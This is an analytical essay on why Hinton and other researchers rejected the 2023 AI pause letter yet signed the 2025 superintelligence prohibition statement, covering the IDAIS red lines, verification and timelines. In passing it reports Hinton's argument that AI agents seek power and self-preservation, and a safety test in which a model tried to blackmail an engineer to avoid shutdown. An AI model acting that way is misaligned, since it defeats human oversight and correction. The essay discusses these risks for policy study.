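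| | Feasibility objection in 2023 | Framing objection in 2023 | Signed the superintelligence statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | No way to make everyone stop, or to monitor them | Remedy: cheaper computing makes the end of a halt more dangerous | Apparently not |
| Altman | None recorded | Threshold: unclear where to pause, and silent on work built on GPT-4 | No |
| Yudkowsky | None; he refused for other reasons | Duration, danger and remedy: all fell short | Unknown |
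| Aaronson | None in his post | Duration and danger: no reason for six months, no test for resuming, inconsistent fears | Unknown |

Altman did not sign the 2025 statement. Tegmark approached the heads of the major American AI companies about it and wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that none of them chose to sign. He may not have included Hassabis in that group, since Hassabis runs a London laboratory with an American owner. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urges Hassabis to sign, which implies that he had not.

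There is only indirect evidence on whether Yudkowsky and Aaronson signed the 2025 statement. Thezvi reported that Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, supported the statement, but this does not establish that Yudkowsky did. In a blog post about the book, with the same title, Aaronson wrote that he had "failed to see as far ahead as they did" and should at least update his views. He had clearly moved towards their position, but that doesn't show that he signed. Apart from Hinton, thezvi is the only declared critic of the pause letter known to have signed in 2025.

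### Signers who did not expect a pause

The people who did sign had many of the same doubts. In the spring of 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, some through online questionnaires, and spoke with 21 people. A summary appeared in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American society for computing.

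*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause". Some did not think a pause was the right step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

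They signed mainly because they wanted people to pay attention. Some were thinking of the developers. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others hoped to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with the public attention to AI's risks even if the moratorium failed. The Guardian (2023) reported in September that even Tegmark, the letter's organiser, had not expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4.

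The study is small, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. Most of the conversations took place about a month after the letter appeared, when no laboratory had agreed to stop, and some signers may have remembered being more sceptical than they were. Struckman and Kupiec did not survey people who had declined to sign, so their results cannot show whether doubt was more common in that group. But even a few signers who sincerely doubted that a pause would happen are enough to show that such doubt did not always keep people off the letter. Hinton's prediction that no pause would happen, which many signers shared, therefore cannot by itself explain why he stayed off.

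Some researchers who objected to the letter's framing signed it anyway. James Koppel, a programming researcher, thought, much like Yudkowsky, that nobody could safely develop AI more powerful than GPT-4. He signed because he would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously". Vardi signed while insisting that "Doomsday is not upon us". Both wanted to raise an alarm, even by signing a text they thought badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Hinton, who did not sign, saw signing differently. Yudkowsky treated it as agreement with the text, and Hinton as a request that somebody might grant. Hassabis and Altman had another reason for caution that hardly any of the academics shared, because their signatures would have looked like promises to stop their own training runs.

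## May 2023 to September 2025: the positions Hinton and others took between the two texts

Days after NPR reported that he had refused to sign the pause letter, Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, where his name comes first. In its single sentence, the signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Bengio and Russell, who had signed the pause letter, and Hassabis and Altman, who had not. Ya-Qin Zhang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a former president of the technology company Baidu, also signed, and he would sign the superintelligence statement in 2025.

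The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about the worst risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously, so that each worried expert would know that others were worried too. Signing was enough to achieve this, and no laboratory had to stop work and no government had to check on a rival. Hinton's feasibility objection, that it was silly to sign petitions for a halt that was not going to happen, therefore does not apply. Most of the framing objections do not apply either, since the sentence contains no threshold and no time limit. Hassabis and Altman could sign it without promising anything about their own training runs.

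For the same reason, a signature on the extinction statement is weak evidence of what the signer wanted done. Someone who thinks preventing extinction should be a global priority may want more money for safety research, as Hinton did, or licences for AI developers, or a complete ban. The signers did endorse the view that AI might end humanity, which is a premise of many arguments for a prohibition. But Hinton already held that view in May 2023, when he was arguing against a pause.

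### A halt that depends on what AI can do

Hinton endorsed a kind of halt well before October 2025. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached "certain capability milestones". Their co-authors included Russell, Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua who would also sign the superintelligence statement. The group released a first version on 24 October 2023, according to a notice from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). In the version the journal Science published in May 2024, they wrote that governments must be prepared to halt development of exceptionally capable systems "in response to worrying capabilities", until adequate protections are ready.

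This is in outline a conditional prohibition, which, unlike the pause, would start only once AI showed dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues wanted rules that were politically feasible despite disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Strict requirements would apply if it advanced quickly and relax if it slowed, so someone who doubted AI would advance quickly could accept them without expecting them to matter much. Two years later, Thezvi made a similar point about the superintelligence statement.

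Improvements in training algorithms are also a technical reason to define a limit by capability instead of computation. Bengio and colleagues reported that these algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a laboratory could stay within a fixed computation limit and train a model that would once have needed about six times as much computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant.

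Capability is much harder to measure, though. The same paper says that tests can sometimes reveal dangerous abilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", and that people often discover a model's abilities only after its release. Regulators who want to stop short of a dangerous level therefore have to leave a large safety margin. A large enough margin would mean limiting training runs before anyone has shown that the resulting model would be dangerous, as the pause letter's signers had wanted.

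### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. At these small meetings, Chinese and Western scientists agree on a joint statement. According to IDAIS, Yao and Zhang signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists all three as signatories of a fourth statement, from Shanghai.

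| Statement | What the signers wanted to limit | How they wanted to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Systems that cross "red lines", which they left undefined | Immediate shutdown, including all copies; developers must satisfy regulators during training and before deployment |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Systems that cross any of five named red lines | Registration of large training runs; access to world markets only for countries that meet shared standards |
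| Venice, September 2024 | Models above "early-warning" levels of capability | Proof of safety before deployment, and possibly before further training |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Actions that AI must never take | Safety testing and monitoring; an international body to coordinate verification |

The Oxford signers came close to saying that developers must prove a system safe before they finish building it. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) quotes Russell's blunter version, that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." But the signers left others to decide what a system must not do.

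The Beijing signers supplied a list. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no AI system should:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to this and help with it;
- take actions to unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously;
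- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Except for the rule about power, which is purely about conduct, the rules concern what a system can do or help people to do. Read literally, those rules rule out superintelligence, because a superintelligence would presumably be able to plan a cyberattack, design a pathogen and write the software for its own successor.

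The signers probably did not intend this. They called for institutions to "govern AGI development safely and inclusively", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly human abilities in every area. People who wanted to forbid such systems would not ask for institutions to share out their benefits. They may have thought that a system is not "able" to attack anyone if its safeguards reliably prevent it. IDAIS summarises the statement as a call for "prohibiting development" of systems with these abilities. That summary is fair if it is read as prohibiting particular dangerous abilities, not general intelligence as such.

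The Venice signers came closest to the 2025 text. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to build, in the longer term, an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, an analysis that "would convince the scientific community" that the design was safe. The superintelligence statement also requires scientific agreement, but its signers would hold back every developer until scientists broadly agreed, while the Venice signers would have let each developer go ahead once it had made its case. The Venice signers also didn't ask for the public's consent.

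The Venice statement matters to Hinton's case mainly because it addresses verification. In 2023 he had said it would be almost impossible to check whether countries were doing AI research in secret. In Venice he joined a call for funding to develop ways of checking, including independent audits, tamper-evident software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. States might eventually use these to verify one another's declarations of large training runs. The signers also noted that trusted verification had allowed rival states to reach agreements in the past.

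Calling for research on verification is consistent with what Hinton said in 2023, since the reason for such research can be that verification does not yet work. But in 2023 he gave the difficulty of verification as a reason not to ask for a halt, and by September 2024 he was treating it as a problem to solve. The evidence for his later position is his signature on a long joint text, which is weaker than a statement in his own words because a signer need not agree with every sentence.

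The statements did not move steadily towards a ban defined by capability. The Shanghai demands were partly about conduct, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes the statement's red lines as "behavioral" in its *Special Edition* newsletter. The Shanghai signers were more alarmed than earlier signers because they thought some existing systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, but they proposed safety testing, verifiable red lines and AI that is safe by design. Signing all four statements did not amount to calling for a general prohibition on superintelligence.

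### Hinton's case against slowing down

In early 2024, a few months after the first version of the paper and shortly before the Beijing meeting, Hinton was still arguing against a slowdown. At a talk in Toronto, reported in IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, someone asked him whether AI was moving too fast. He agreed, but said, "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down." He gave this as the key reason he had not signed the pause letter.

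In part of his answer, he repeated the feasibility objection with a new example. He said people at OpenAI had tried to slow things down in a situation "slanted entirely in favor of safety, and profits still won". He was referring to November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, who was back in charge within days. The example supports his doubt that companies will restrain themselves, even when their formal structure is meant to help them do so. It is weaker evidence about governments, which can impose a rule on all companies at once.

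He also said that slowing down was "not the main point", which he had not argued so directly in May 2023. For him, the main point was to work out how to make AI benevolent, and he wanted a huge effort to go into this. His objection to the emphasis on slowing down would apply even if every country could enforce a pause. An obvious reply is that a slowdown would give researchers more time to solve the problem.

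Hinton's view is more plausible if effort is much scarcer than time. On the crude assumption that progress on safety is proportional to resources multiplied by time, raising safety's share of resources from 1 per cent to a third would achieve as much as making the available time 33 times longer. A six-month pause would add very little by comparison. But governments could do both, and if superintelligence were only a few years away, even a large research programme might run out of time.

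Hinton did want some restrictions. He told the audience that the most important regulation would be one against open-sourcing big models, which he compared to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. In an April 2025 CBS interview, reported by the trade publication PPC Land, he explained that training a big model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but once a company releases the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, someone else can adapt it for harmful purposes for perhaps a few million. A rule against release does not slow the leading laboratories, so Hinton could oppose a general slowdown and still support limits on what companies release, or on systems with specific dangerous abilities. He did not spell out how these positions fitted together.

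### His estimates of 2025

In the same CBS interview, Hinton said superintelligence might arrive in 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". PPC Land describes this as a shorter timeline than the one he had given CBS in March 2023. He said AI had developed even faster than he had expected. He pointed to agents, which can act in the world as well as answer questions, and to models that work through a problem in writing before answering.

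The range of 4 to 19 years looks like an older estimate of 5 to 20 years with one year taken off, and it did not come from a calculation. Worth reported that in August Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that most experts expected superintelligence in 5 to 20 years, but that "it could be just a few years". Even a range this wide is useful for judging the two texts. If superintelligence were 19 years away, a prohibition could be in place for a long time before it stopped anyone's work, but if it were four years away, companies might soon have to change their plans.

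Hinton put the chance that AI would take control from humans at 10 to 20 per cent, and called this "just a wild guess". In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he first says that the probability is very likely between 1 and 99 per cent, and that nearly all experts can agree on that. He then chose a figure within that range, remarking that he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Elon Musk. The wider range alone gives no reason to prefer 10 per cent over 50 per cent.

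He had arguments for taking the risk seriously, though they do not produce a number either. There are very few cases, he told CBS, of a less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a record of his appearance at a United Nations AI event in July, he explained how the danger could arise without anyone intending it:

1. To be useful, an AI agent must be able to set itself smaller goals on the way to the goal that people give it.
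2. Having more power helps with almost any goal, so the agent will tend to seek it.
3. The agent cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so it will also try to survive.

As evidence, he cited a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. This happened in a safety test, so it shows that a model may do this under some conditions but not how often it would in ordinary use.

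Hinton's figure also referred to different events at different times. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that in December 2024 he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within three decades. Fortune (2025) reported that in June he gave the same range for AI "displacing and wiping out humans". At the July event the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, suggested about 20 per cent within 20 years, and Hinton replied, "More or less, yes," adding that these numbers were "all just gut feelings". Losing control is not the same as extinction, and the same probability over 20 years implies a greater danger each year than over 30, so these figures do not establish a trend. They do show that he thought a catastrophe was a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

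### Why rivals might cooperate

Hinton had said in 2023 that China would carry on if America stopped, and also that the two countries could cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. He did not explain then how both could be true, but he did in July 2025 in Shanghai, where he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, China's main AI event. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he told Jin and Qian. He said no country wants AI to take over, so a country that found a way to prevent it "would be very happy to share it". He suggested that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* also reports that he accepted that countries' interests in the AI race might diverge.

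On this account, countries keep racing and share only their safety methods, so Hinton was not taking back his claim that China would not stop. But a government might hesitate to share those methods, because methods for controlling AI often make it more useful too. For example, companies learned to train chatbots to follow instructions partly to make them safer, and the same training made them far better products.

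His premise also supports a stronger conclusion than the one he drew. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, then building one first is no advantage, and every country has a selfish reason to want nobody to build one. The claim that China would never stop is therefore much less convincing for superintelligence than it was for models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, which seemed likely to bring profits and weapons without an obvious risk of takeover. But this argument holds only if governments believe the danger is real and none thinks it alone could keep control.

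Chinese officials had given some grounds for hope. In October 2023 the foreign ministry supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. At the Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible". Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has a strong motive to look for such signals. Concordia AI reports that Li also said humans should always control AI, and that China proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, though with few details and no timetable. Hinton met Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, and a vice minister of science and technology. All of this suggests that China wanted to take part in governing AI, but it did not include an offer to halt AI development.

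Dong (2025), a Tsinghua scholar who discussed Hinton's speech that September, was less encouraged. Dong wrote in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that scientists and policymakers from several countries had "nodded gravely", but that their apparent consensus hid "a profound paradox", even though experts had identified shared risks at one conference after another. Countries can agree about a danger for years while each waits for the others to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

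In Shanghai, Hinton compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either train it not to attack or get rid of it. "For AI, we have no way to eliminate it," he said, which left training. He didn't mention the option of stopping AI before it became superintelligent, which is roughly what the superintelligence statement would do. In August he proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct, so that "super-intelligent caring AI mothers" would not want people to die, Fortune reported. This proposal assumes that someone will build superintelligence. It doesn't argue for a prohibition, though it is compatible with one that would allow superintelligence once scientists agreed that such a method worked.

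### Hinton's 2023 premises in September 2025

In September 2025 Hinton, Yao and Zhang signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, had organised for the opening of the United Nations General Assembly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also signed. The signers asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not say what the lines should be.

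In May 2023 Hinton had thought it silly to sign a petition for something that was not going to happen. Nobody could have been confident that governments would agree on red lines within 15 months, yet he signed the call for them to do so. Either he now thought such an agreement was much more likely than a pause had been, or he no longer judged petitions mainly by their chance of success. He did not explain the change.

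Two of his premises had changed as well. He had come to expect superintelligence sooner, which weakens his remark to the BBC that AI would do far more good than harm in the shorter term, because that safe period might now be short. He had also signed the Venice and Shanghai statements and the call for red lines, which all treat verification as achievable, at least with more research. He had not, however, publicly withdrawn his claim that it was almost impossible.

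Hinton's view of the companies had, if anything, hardened. He told CBS that they were lobbying for less regulation because they wanted short-term profits. He still expected great benefits from AI, including better diagnoses and AI tutors that could help people learn three or four times as fast. He still put safety research first, although he now asked companies to devote about a third of their computing resources to it, rather than the half he had once suggested. He had not said that China would stop if America did, but he had added a reason for both countries to fear the same thing.

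## October 2025: who signed the prohibition, and what they said about it

Hinton signed the superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. Nolan (2025) reported his signature, along with Bengio's and Russell's, in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. Four other AI researchers who seem not to have signed the 2023 pause letter also signed the statement: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Leo Gao of OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Of these five, only Hinton has a documented refusal in 2023, and only Kokotajlo has a documented reason for signing in 2025.

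### Checking the names against the 2023 list

None of the five appears in the first 1,341 entries of *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy of the pause letter's signatories that the careers blog Career Settler posted that March. Bengio and Russell head the list, and John Hopfield, who would share the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics with Hinton, is fourteenth. Early names could be fake, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*, a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded, confirms that Bengio signed.

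Those entries amount to only about 4 per cent of the letter's eventual 31,810 signatures, and some people appear in them twice, so a missing name is weak evidence on its own that the person didn't sign. The evidence is a little stronger for Yao, because the list puts eminent scientists near the top. Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner like Yao, is number 63, and Yao would probably be near him if he had signed in the first few days. But Yao, Zhang, Gao or Kokotajlo could have signed later.

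It isn't known whether Yao and Zhang refused to sign the pause letter, ignored it or never received an invitation. Career Settler lists Xiaoxuan Jia, an associate professor at Tsinghua, and Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University among its signatories, so working in China did not by itself keep people from signing. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Zhang had signed the 2025 statement even as AI competition between China and the United States was intensifying, and the Future of Life Institute named Yao in its newsletter. Since the Oxford meeting of October 2023, both men had been asking for the immediate shutdown of AI systems that cross agreed red lines. Signing a conditional prohibition continued a position they had held for two years, and neither is known to have changed his mind.

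Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI when the pause letter came out. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he joined as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned two years later, and refused to promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him about $2 million in equity. Signing the letter in 2023 would have meant asking his own employer to stop. Nobody in the first 1,341 entries on the letter's list of signers gives OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer, although three DeepMind researchers are among the first 25. Signers wrote their own descriptions, so some OpenAI staff may have left out the company's name. Kokotajlo's job plausibly kept him from signing, but this is an inference, and he may simply have disagreed with the letter.

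Gao signed the 2025 call while working at OpenAI. Business Today's *‘Father of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025) called his signature "an unusual move" for someone at a company doing superintelligence research.

The table adds the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who also refused in 2023 and signed in 2025, and three people who signed both texts.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Reason on record |
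|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Refused | Signed | For refusing: a pause would not happen. For signing: none found |
| Yao | Not among the early names | Signed | Not established |
| Zhang | Not among the early names | Signed | Not established |
| Gao | Not among the early names | Signed | Not established |
| Kokotajlo | Not among the early names | Signed | For signing: "basically common sense" |
| Mowshowitz | Refused | Signed | For refusing: a deeply flawed letter. For signing: superintelligence is too dangerous to build under present conditions |
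| Bengio | Signed | Signed | In 2025: AI must be unable to harm people, and the public needs a say |
| Russell | Signed | Signed | In 2025: a dangerous technology needs adequate safety measures |
| Soares | Signed | Signed | In 2025: small differences over wording should not divide people who agree |

Bengio, Russell and Soares signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 call, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila. Axios correctly reported that "many of the same signatories" had backed the 2023 letter, but Hinton, the most famous scientist on the new list, had not.

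### Hinton's unexplained signature

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Hinton does not appear to have said publicly why he signed. In the launch press release, Hardin quoted 13 people, including Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry, but named Hinton without quoting him. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* included a comment that Bengio had written beside his signature. For Hinton's views, it drew on his earlier Nobel speech, in which he had criticised technology companies for chasing "short-term profits".

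Business Today quoted the signers as a group as saying they needed "safety, control, and international cooperation before we move ahead". Those words are not in the statement or its preamble, and nothing connects them to Hinton in particular.

The obvious explanation for Hinton's decision is that the 2025 statement had a narrower target, though he has not said that this persuaded him. The pause letter would have stopped the next model after GPT-4, whereas the statement concerns only superintelligence, which Hinton fears most. This explanation fits what he has said about AI's benefits, since he could oppose superintelligence and still want better medical scans. It also fits his account of why he spoke out in 2023. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao (2025) quotes him as saying that people understood the misuse of AI better than the risk that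 AI "may just take over" once it is smarter than they are.

Hinton had also come to think there was less time left. When Zhao asked what had changed since he left Google, he said that even more money and talent were going into AI, so superintelligence would arrive "even sooner than I expected". He also worried that people might not have enough time to learn to live with it safely. Someone who thinks the danger is closer has more reason to sign almost any text against it, broad or narrow. But Hinton was not talking about the statement, so this explanation is also an inference, and the two explanations could both be true.

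Hinton's comments in the interview also leave it unclear how closely the statement matches his views. Its signers would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably". Hinton told Zhao that the safest course was his own proposal to give AI maternal instincts, so that "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother". He expected technology executives to dislike the idea because they assume that people must stay in charge. He also thought that if one AI mother went rogue, only other AI mothers could restrain her.

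If "controllably" means that people can overrule the AI or switch it off, Hinton's preferred design would probably never meet the statement's terms. But he may understand the word more loosely. He told Zhao that a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, so he seems to count a mother's devotion as a kind of control. Either way, his signature is better evidence that he opposed building superintelligence under present conditions than that he agreed with the exact terms for allowing it.

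### Reasons for signing an imperfect text

Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, said in Hardin's press release that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". He said that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists had to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether because the AI pursues goals its makers never intended or because someone misuses it. He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. The phrase "safely advance" suggests that he regards the prohibition as a condition on building superintelligence, not as a second pause or a permanent refusal.

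Russell called the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers believe has a significant chance of causing human extinction. "Is that too much to ask?" he added. This argument is strong against a developer who accepts that risk, because the developer would only have to act on its own estimate, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the estimate is absurd.

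Someone who thought the 2023 pause letter was hopeless, or aimed at the wrong models, could have made the arguments in both comments.

Kokotajlo defended signing the statement in a reply to Dean Ball, who had objected to the condition that superintelligence be proven safe. In the remarks, which thezvi reproduced, Kokotajlo said he signed because the statement was "basically common sense". He acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that "much work remains to be done". He guessed that the drafters had included the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

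Kokotajlo also recalled hearing colleagues at OpenAI say things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let the company build it. He mentioned this in defence of the statement, and it is most relevant to the demand for strong public buy-in. If his memory is accurate, some people at OpenAI already thought the public might be able to stop them, and saw this as a marketing problem. The statement's signers want to make the public's agreement a requirement. However, Kokotajlo gave no names or dates, and remarks overheard in an office are weak evidence of company policy.

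Nate Soares would have written a different statement, but according to thezvi he supported this one to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", the habit of fighting hardest with people one nearly agrees with. He had done much the same in 2023, when Career Settler lists him as signatory number 324 of the pause letter, as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, his co-author on a later book, refused to sign that letter. The two could hold nearly the same view of the danger and still disagree about signing because they had different standards for what they would sign.

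Kokotajlo's standard for signing is also low, which makes his decision easy to understand but his signature less informative. He agrees that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions. His signature doesn't show what kind of law he would support or whether he thought governments would pass one.

### Mowshowitz, who refused and then signed

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, has given the fullest first-person account of refusing to sign the pause letter in 2023 and then signing the statement. His quick reaction to the letter had been to welcome its existence. In October 2025 he wrote of that reaction, "This was a mistake. I was wrong."

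He thought the letter had weakened the extinction statement, which he considered much better and had been happy to sign. He also thought it had become "a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone who said that advanced AI might be dangerous. Critics could claim that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which he thought was usually false.

Mowshowitz signed the superintelligence statement because he thinks building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that nobody should do it until that changes. He places the statement between the extinction statement and the 2023 pause letter, because it calls for a prohibition but, as he reads it, not for a pause now. He also valued it as a way to create common knowledge of the opposition to superintelligence.

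His own standard differs a little from the one he signed. He does not believe anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and wants the risk to be "very low. Not zero". Like Soares, he signed anyway to avoid fighting over small differences.

Mowshowitz's case shows that someone can refuse to sign the pause letter and later sign the statement without warming to the idea of a pause. He had become more hostile to the letter by the time he signed the statement, and he signed because the request was different. Hinton has not given the same account, so it is not settled that the statement's narrower target explains his signature too. In 2023, Mowshowitz disliked the letter, whereas Hinton mainly thought it would fail.

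In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a funder of AI research explains why he and his partner Gigi signed after holding off on earlier calls for a pause. They had hoped that the leading labs would make more progress on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and that society would do more to prepare. Then, within about a month, they concluded that AI's abilities had advanced "way beyond what anyone is prepared for". They now wanted more time before AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

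The funder describes the statement as calling for a "pause", but Mowshowitz says it is not one. He signed because the world had changed, not because the statement was less demanding than the 2023 letter. He conceded that signing a petition is "a small act without any immediate consequences", but thought it would be wrong not to speak up. His view of petitions was quite unlike Hinton's in 2023.

These two people gave very different reasons for staying off the 2023 letter and signing the 2025 call, so nobody can infer a signer's reasons from those decisions alone. This applies to Hinton, Yao, Zhang and Gao, and for the last three even the decision about the 2023 letter is uncertain.

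### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark thinks the signatures reveal a split in the AI safety community, which he describes in an essay. Members of Camp A believe that superintelligence is inevitable, usually because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first, and safely. Members of Camp B believe that racing to build it is wrong, because superintelligence could escape control, make tyranny possible or cause human extinction.

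Tegmark pointed out that people from both camps signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the signatories, along with Altman and Hassabis. Tegmark wrote that the superintelligence statement "conveniently separates the two groups", and gave the example of the American chief executives who had chosen not to sign it.

This is reasonable evidence about the executives, who were willing to call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority but not to ask for a prohibition on what their companies were trying to build. It is weaker evidence of two camps, because Tegmark defines one camp mainly by what its members think will happen and the other by what its members think should happen. A person can believe that a race to superintelligence is both terrible and unstoppable. Hinton came close to this view in May 2023, when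 he thought it might be sensible to stop developing AI but was sure that nobody would. He did not conclude that his own side should win, so he belonged to neither camp then. It is unclear which of his beliefs had changed by the time he signed.

Several people who didn't sign the statement also don't fit well in Camp A. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* cites remarks in which Elon Musk and Hassabis say they would slow down if they could, and Amodei wishes for more time. The essay argues that the statement asks for little more than this. One OpenAI employee has written that he opposes a pause on AI, partly because unused computing power would pile up until the pause ended, as Hassabis feared. He would happily support a pre-emptive ban on dangerous superintelligence, however. Tegmark mentions someone at a leading company who would have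 signed if he hadn't feared for his career. Tegmark invited employees in that position to pledge to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did.

Some employees signed anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in leadership. It counts none at Meta. The institute's newsletter had mentioned Meta researchers among the signers, but it may have included people who had left the company. Fifteen signatures are very few for companies with thousands of employees, but Tegmark's example suggests that some others agreed and kept quiet.

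These 15 people also complicate the idea of Camp B, because they work for companies racing to build superintelligence and have asked for it to be prohibited. That is not necessarily hypocritical. An engineer may think that quitting would achieve nothing, because a colleague would take over the work, but that a rule binding every company would achieve a great deal. Camp B also has to include both Mowshowitz, who opposes building superintelligence but did not read the statement as a call to pause, and people who wanted AI development to stop that day.

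The Future of Life Institute checked eight AI companies, five American (counting Google DeepMind) and three Chinese. The only leader it found among the signatories was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company z.AI. His signature did not commit z.AI to stopping anything, and his reasons are not established. Still, he runs a Chinese company, and in 2023 Hinton had given China as the reason a halt would fail.

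## Whether the prohibition escapes the objections made to the pause

Moving the limit from GPT-4 to superintelligence makes a large difference to some objections to the 2023 pause and hardly any to others. Critics said that the pause would deprive the world of some of AI's benefits, that rivals would not stop, that nobody could check whether they had stopped, and that the letter set the wrong threshold. Anyone who dismissed the pause as hopeless and then signed the prohibition in 2025 can look inconsistent, because a worldwide ban on superintelligence needs at least as much cooperation between governments as a six-month pause and could last for decades.

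### Lost benefits

The objection that a pause would delay AI's benefits is much weaker against the prohibition. Hinton's examples from 2023, such as medical scans and flood forecasts, do not need an AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. Tegmark drew the same distinction in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate about the statement hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Tegmark wanted companies to keep building tools such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He thought that reaching superintelligence safely in 20 years would be much better than rushing to it in three.

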